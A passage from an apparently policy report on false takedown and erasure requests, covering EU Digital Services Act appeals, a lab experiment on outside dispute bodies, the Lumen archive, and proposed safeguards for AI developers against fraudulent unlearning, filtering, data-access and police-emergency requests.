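- They assume that the company and the accuser know the law better.
- They expect the company to ignore them.
- They fear retaliation, for instance that the company will show their posts to fewer people.

Tax Policy Associates points out that attackers can file complaints automatically and in bulk, while a victim will probably have to write each counter-notice individually.

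### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires less of people who appeal a removal. Article 17 requires hosts to give users reasons for a removal. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. Users do not have to swear an oath or give the accuser their address. The platform can restore the material immediately but must do so only if the complaint shows that the removal was wrong.

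Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, free or for a small fee. The body should normally decide within 90 days. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds the user's costs. However, the decision does not bind the platform.

These rights apply to platforms that show users' material to the public, with an exemption for small companies. They probably do not cover private chatbots or search engines, so they would not have helped Helsinki Times.

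People can misuse appeals too, and the Act lets platforms suspend those who do. Platforms have used this rule against abuse almost entirely on people who contest decisions. The figures Maynard compiled for late 2025 work out to nearly 3,800 suspensions for unfounded complaints, mainly appeals, for every one over unfounded notices. However, most of the suspensions came from YouTube, and people may appeal more often than they send notices.

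### An experiment with an outside dispute body

Fiala and Husovec tested whether an outside body can reduce over-removal. They paired 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In each pair, one student played the company and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" stood for removing material and "no" for keeping it, although the students did not know this. The other student played the creator of the material and had 30 seconds to study the maze. Half the mazes had a solution.

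Both players started each round with ten tokens. A removal, even a wrong one, cost the creator four tokens and the company nothing. Each time the company wrongly kept material, its risk of losing all its earnings from a set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. The creator could pay two tokens for a counter-notice, but the computer forwarded only one in four to the company, which could then reverse the removal.

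In about half the groups, a creator whose counter-notice failed could pay five tokens to appeal to an outside body, which the researchers had programmed to always rule correctly. If the creator won, the removal was reversed and the company paid the creator eight tokens. Winners ended the round with 11 tokens and losers with minus one, while creators who accepted the removal kept six. If the company rejected every counter-notice, contesting a removal was worthwhile only for creators who were more than about 58% sure they were right.

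| Result, last 15 rounds | Without the outside body | With the outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Company's first decision was wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Creator contested a removal | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcome was correct | 58% | 75% |
| Company's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Creators used 90 of their 97 opportunities to appeal to the outside body, and won 58 times. Most of the improvement came from these appeals rather than from companies deciding more carefully. The fall in wrong first decisions was too small to be statistically significant. Companies' first decisions did become more accurate on easy mazes (74% correct, compared with 61% without the outside body), but not on difficult ones.

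The outside body in the game was always right, which makes the result look better than it would with a real dispute body, which makes mistakes and whose decisions platforms can ignore under the Digital Services Act. The evidence is also weaker when each group is compared with its own earlier rounds. Groups that gained access to the outside body went from 70% correct outcomes to 75%, which could be chance. Fiala and Husovec think this comparison understates the benefit, because companies without an outside body wrongly removed more material as they gained experience. The game had no player who sent the notices, so it did not test how attackers would respond.

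In the earlier cost model, a company can justify spending more on review when more people appeal. Suppose that half of all requests are valid and that removal costs the company $2, but that it now pays $200 whenever someone successfully appeals against a wrongful removal. If 1% of the people affected appeal, the company can justify spending up to $2 on reviewing each request, compared with $1 without the payment. If half of them appeal, it can justify $51. Refunding the costs of people who appeal would therefore achieve little unless companies also told those affected about the removal.

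### What public records add

A public archive can reveal a campaign that no single victim could see. Tax Policy Associates found 180 suspicious notices by searching Lumen for one odd phrase. Google's labels on results pages, which mention removals, also let people other than the victim investigate. In EDMO's *Whitewashing the web*, a researcher studying the disputed hospitals deal in Malta describes noticing something wrong when these labels kept appearing.

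Lumen has become less open, partly to protect personal information. Since 2015 it has kept individual notices out of search engines, and in May 2019 it restricted what ordinary visitors can see of the web addresses in each notice (Lumen, 2019). A victim can still search the archive by domain name (Southern, 2026, *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google*), but has to know the archive exists.

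An entry in Lumen shows only that somebody sent a notice, not that anyone copied anything or that the notice was a successful attack. The archive also cannot identify a sender who used a false name. Some people try to hide the record. Google says it refused an anti-piracy organisation's request to remove search results linking to takedown requests by one of the organisation's own clients.

An AI developer could keep a similar record of its filters and deletions. It would have to leave out the names in erasure requests, but it could publish the date, the legal basis, the type of data and whether it had changed a filter or the model itself. It could give vetted researchers more detail. The record could reveal a sudden wave of requests about the same subject, though it would not help a particular victim recover anything.

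### AI duties where nobody can object

Counter-notice works only if someone learns of the decision, is harmed by it and can show that it was wrong. A researcher meets all three conditions if a hosting platform removes her dataset because of a false copyright notice. But many of an AI developer's other duties affect people who never learn what happened. The Take It Down Act also has no counter-notice procedure, though the person who posted the image can at least see that it has been removed.

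The table sets out possible substitutes, most of which are proposals.

| False request | Who suffers | Why they may not object | Possible substitute | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn data from a model | The model's users | They do not know about the request | Keep the previous weights for a fixed period | Developers can already do this; a legal rule allowing it is a proposal |
| Block a name or text in a chatbot's answers | The author of the text, or people with the same name | Nothing shows that a filter is responsible | Label the blocked answer and offer an appeal | Google labels copyright removals in search; a similar label for chatbots is a proposal |
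| Send somebody's data to an impostor | The account holder | The company is writing to the impostor | Alert the account's existing email address, then wait a few days | Proposal |
| Report an invented incident to a US state | The developer | Officials need not tell it about the report | A right of reply before any penalty | The EU gives developers some rights of defence; a specific right for false public reports in the US is a proposal |
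| Disclose data for an invented police emergency | The user | The developer may have to keep the request secret at first | Notify the user later | OpenAI and Anthropic normally notify users, with exceptions; a deadline after emergencies is a proposal |

Restoring saved weights is the closest equivalent to restoring removed content, because it lets the developer undo the whole deletion at once. But the old weights still contain whatever the requester wanted removed, so keeping them indefinitely would defeat an honest request. The developer could restrict access to them, stop using them to answer questions and delete them 30 days after releasing the new version. European regulators would have to decide whether this is compatible with the duty to erase data without undue delay. If the developer discovered an attack after the 30 days, it might have to retrain the model.

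Somebody would also have to look for the damage during those 30 days. Users cannot object to a deletion they don't know about, so the developer could give the job to a team that did not carry out the deletion. The team would compare the model's refusals, reasoning and harmless knowledge before and after the deletion, and could order the old weights restored. It should report to somebody other than the manager responsible for meeting the deletion deadline.

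A delay works best when the law allows time for it and the company cannot undo its action. An access request meets both conditions. Suppose an impostor uses a new email address to request a woman's chatbot conversations. If the developer alerts her usual address and waits seven days, it still has more than three weeks left to meet the one-month deadline. An abusive partner who controls her email could delete the alert, so the developer should also show it inside her account.

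A developer's right of reply would need limits, because it could help the developer identify and punish a genuine whistleblower. Officials could describe the alleged incident without naming the reporter or passing on their exact words. They should also be free to act on an urgent warning before the developer replies. If the report was false, the developer's logs could help prove that, and officials could record the correction beside the original.

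Notifying a user after a disclosure cannot recover the data, but it could warn a stalking victim that her stalker may know where she lives. She might also tell the developer that there was never an emergency, which would expose the forgery and help the developer recognise the next one. Lawmakers could require developers to notify users within 90 days unless a court extended the period, since police sometimes need secrecy for longer, especially when the user is a suspect. The developer should use contact details it already holds, not any supplied with the police request.
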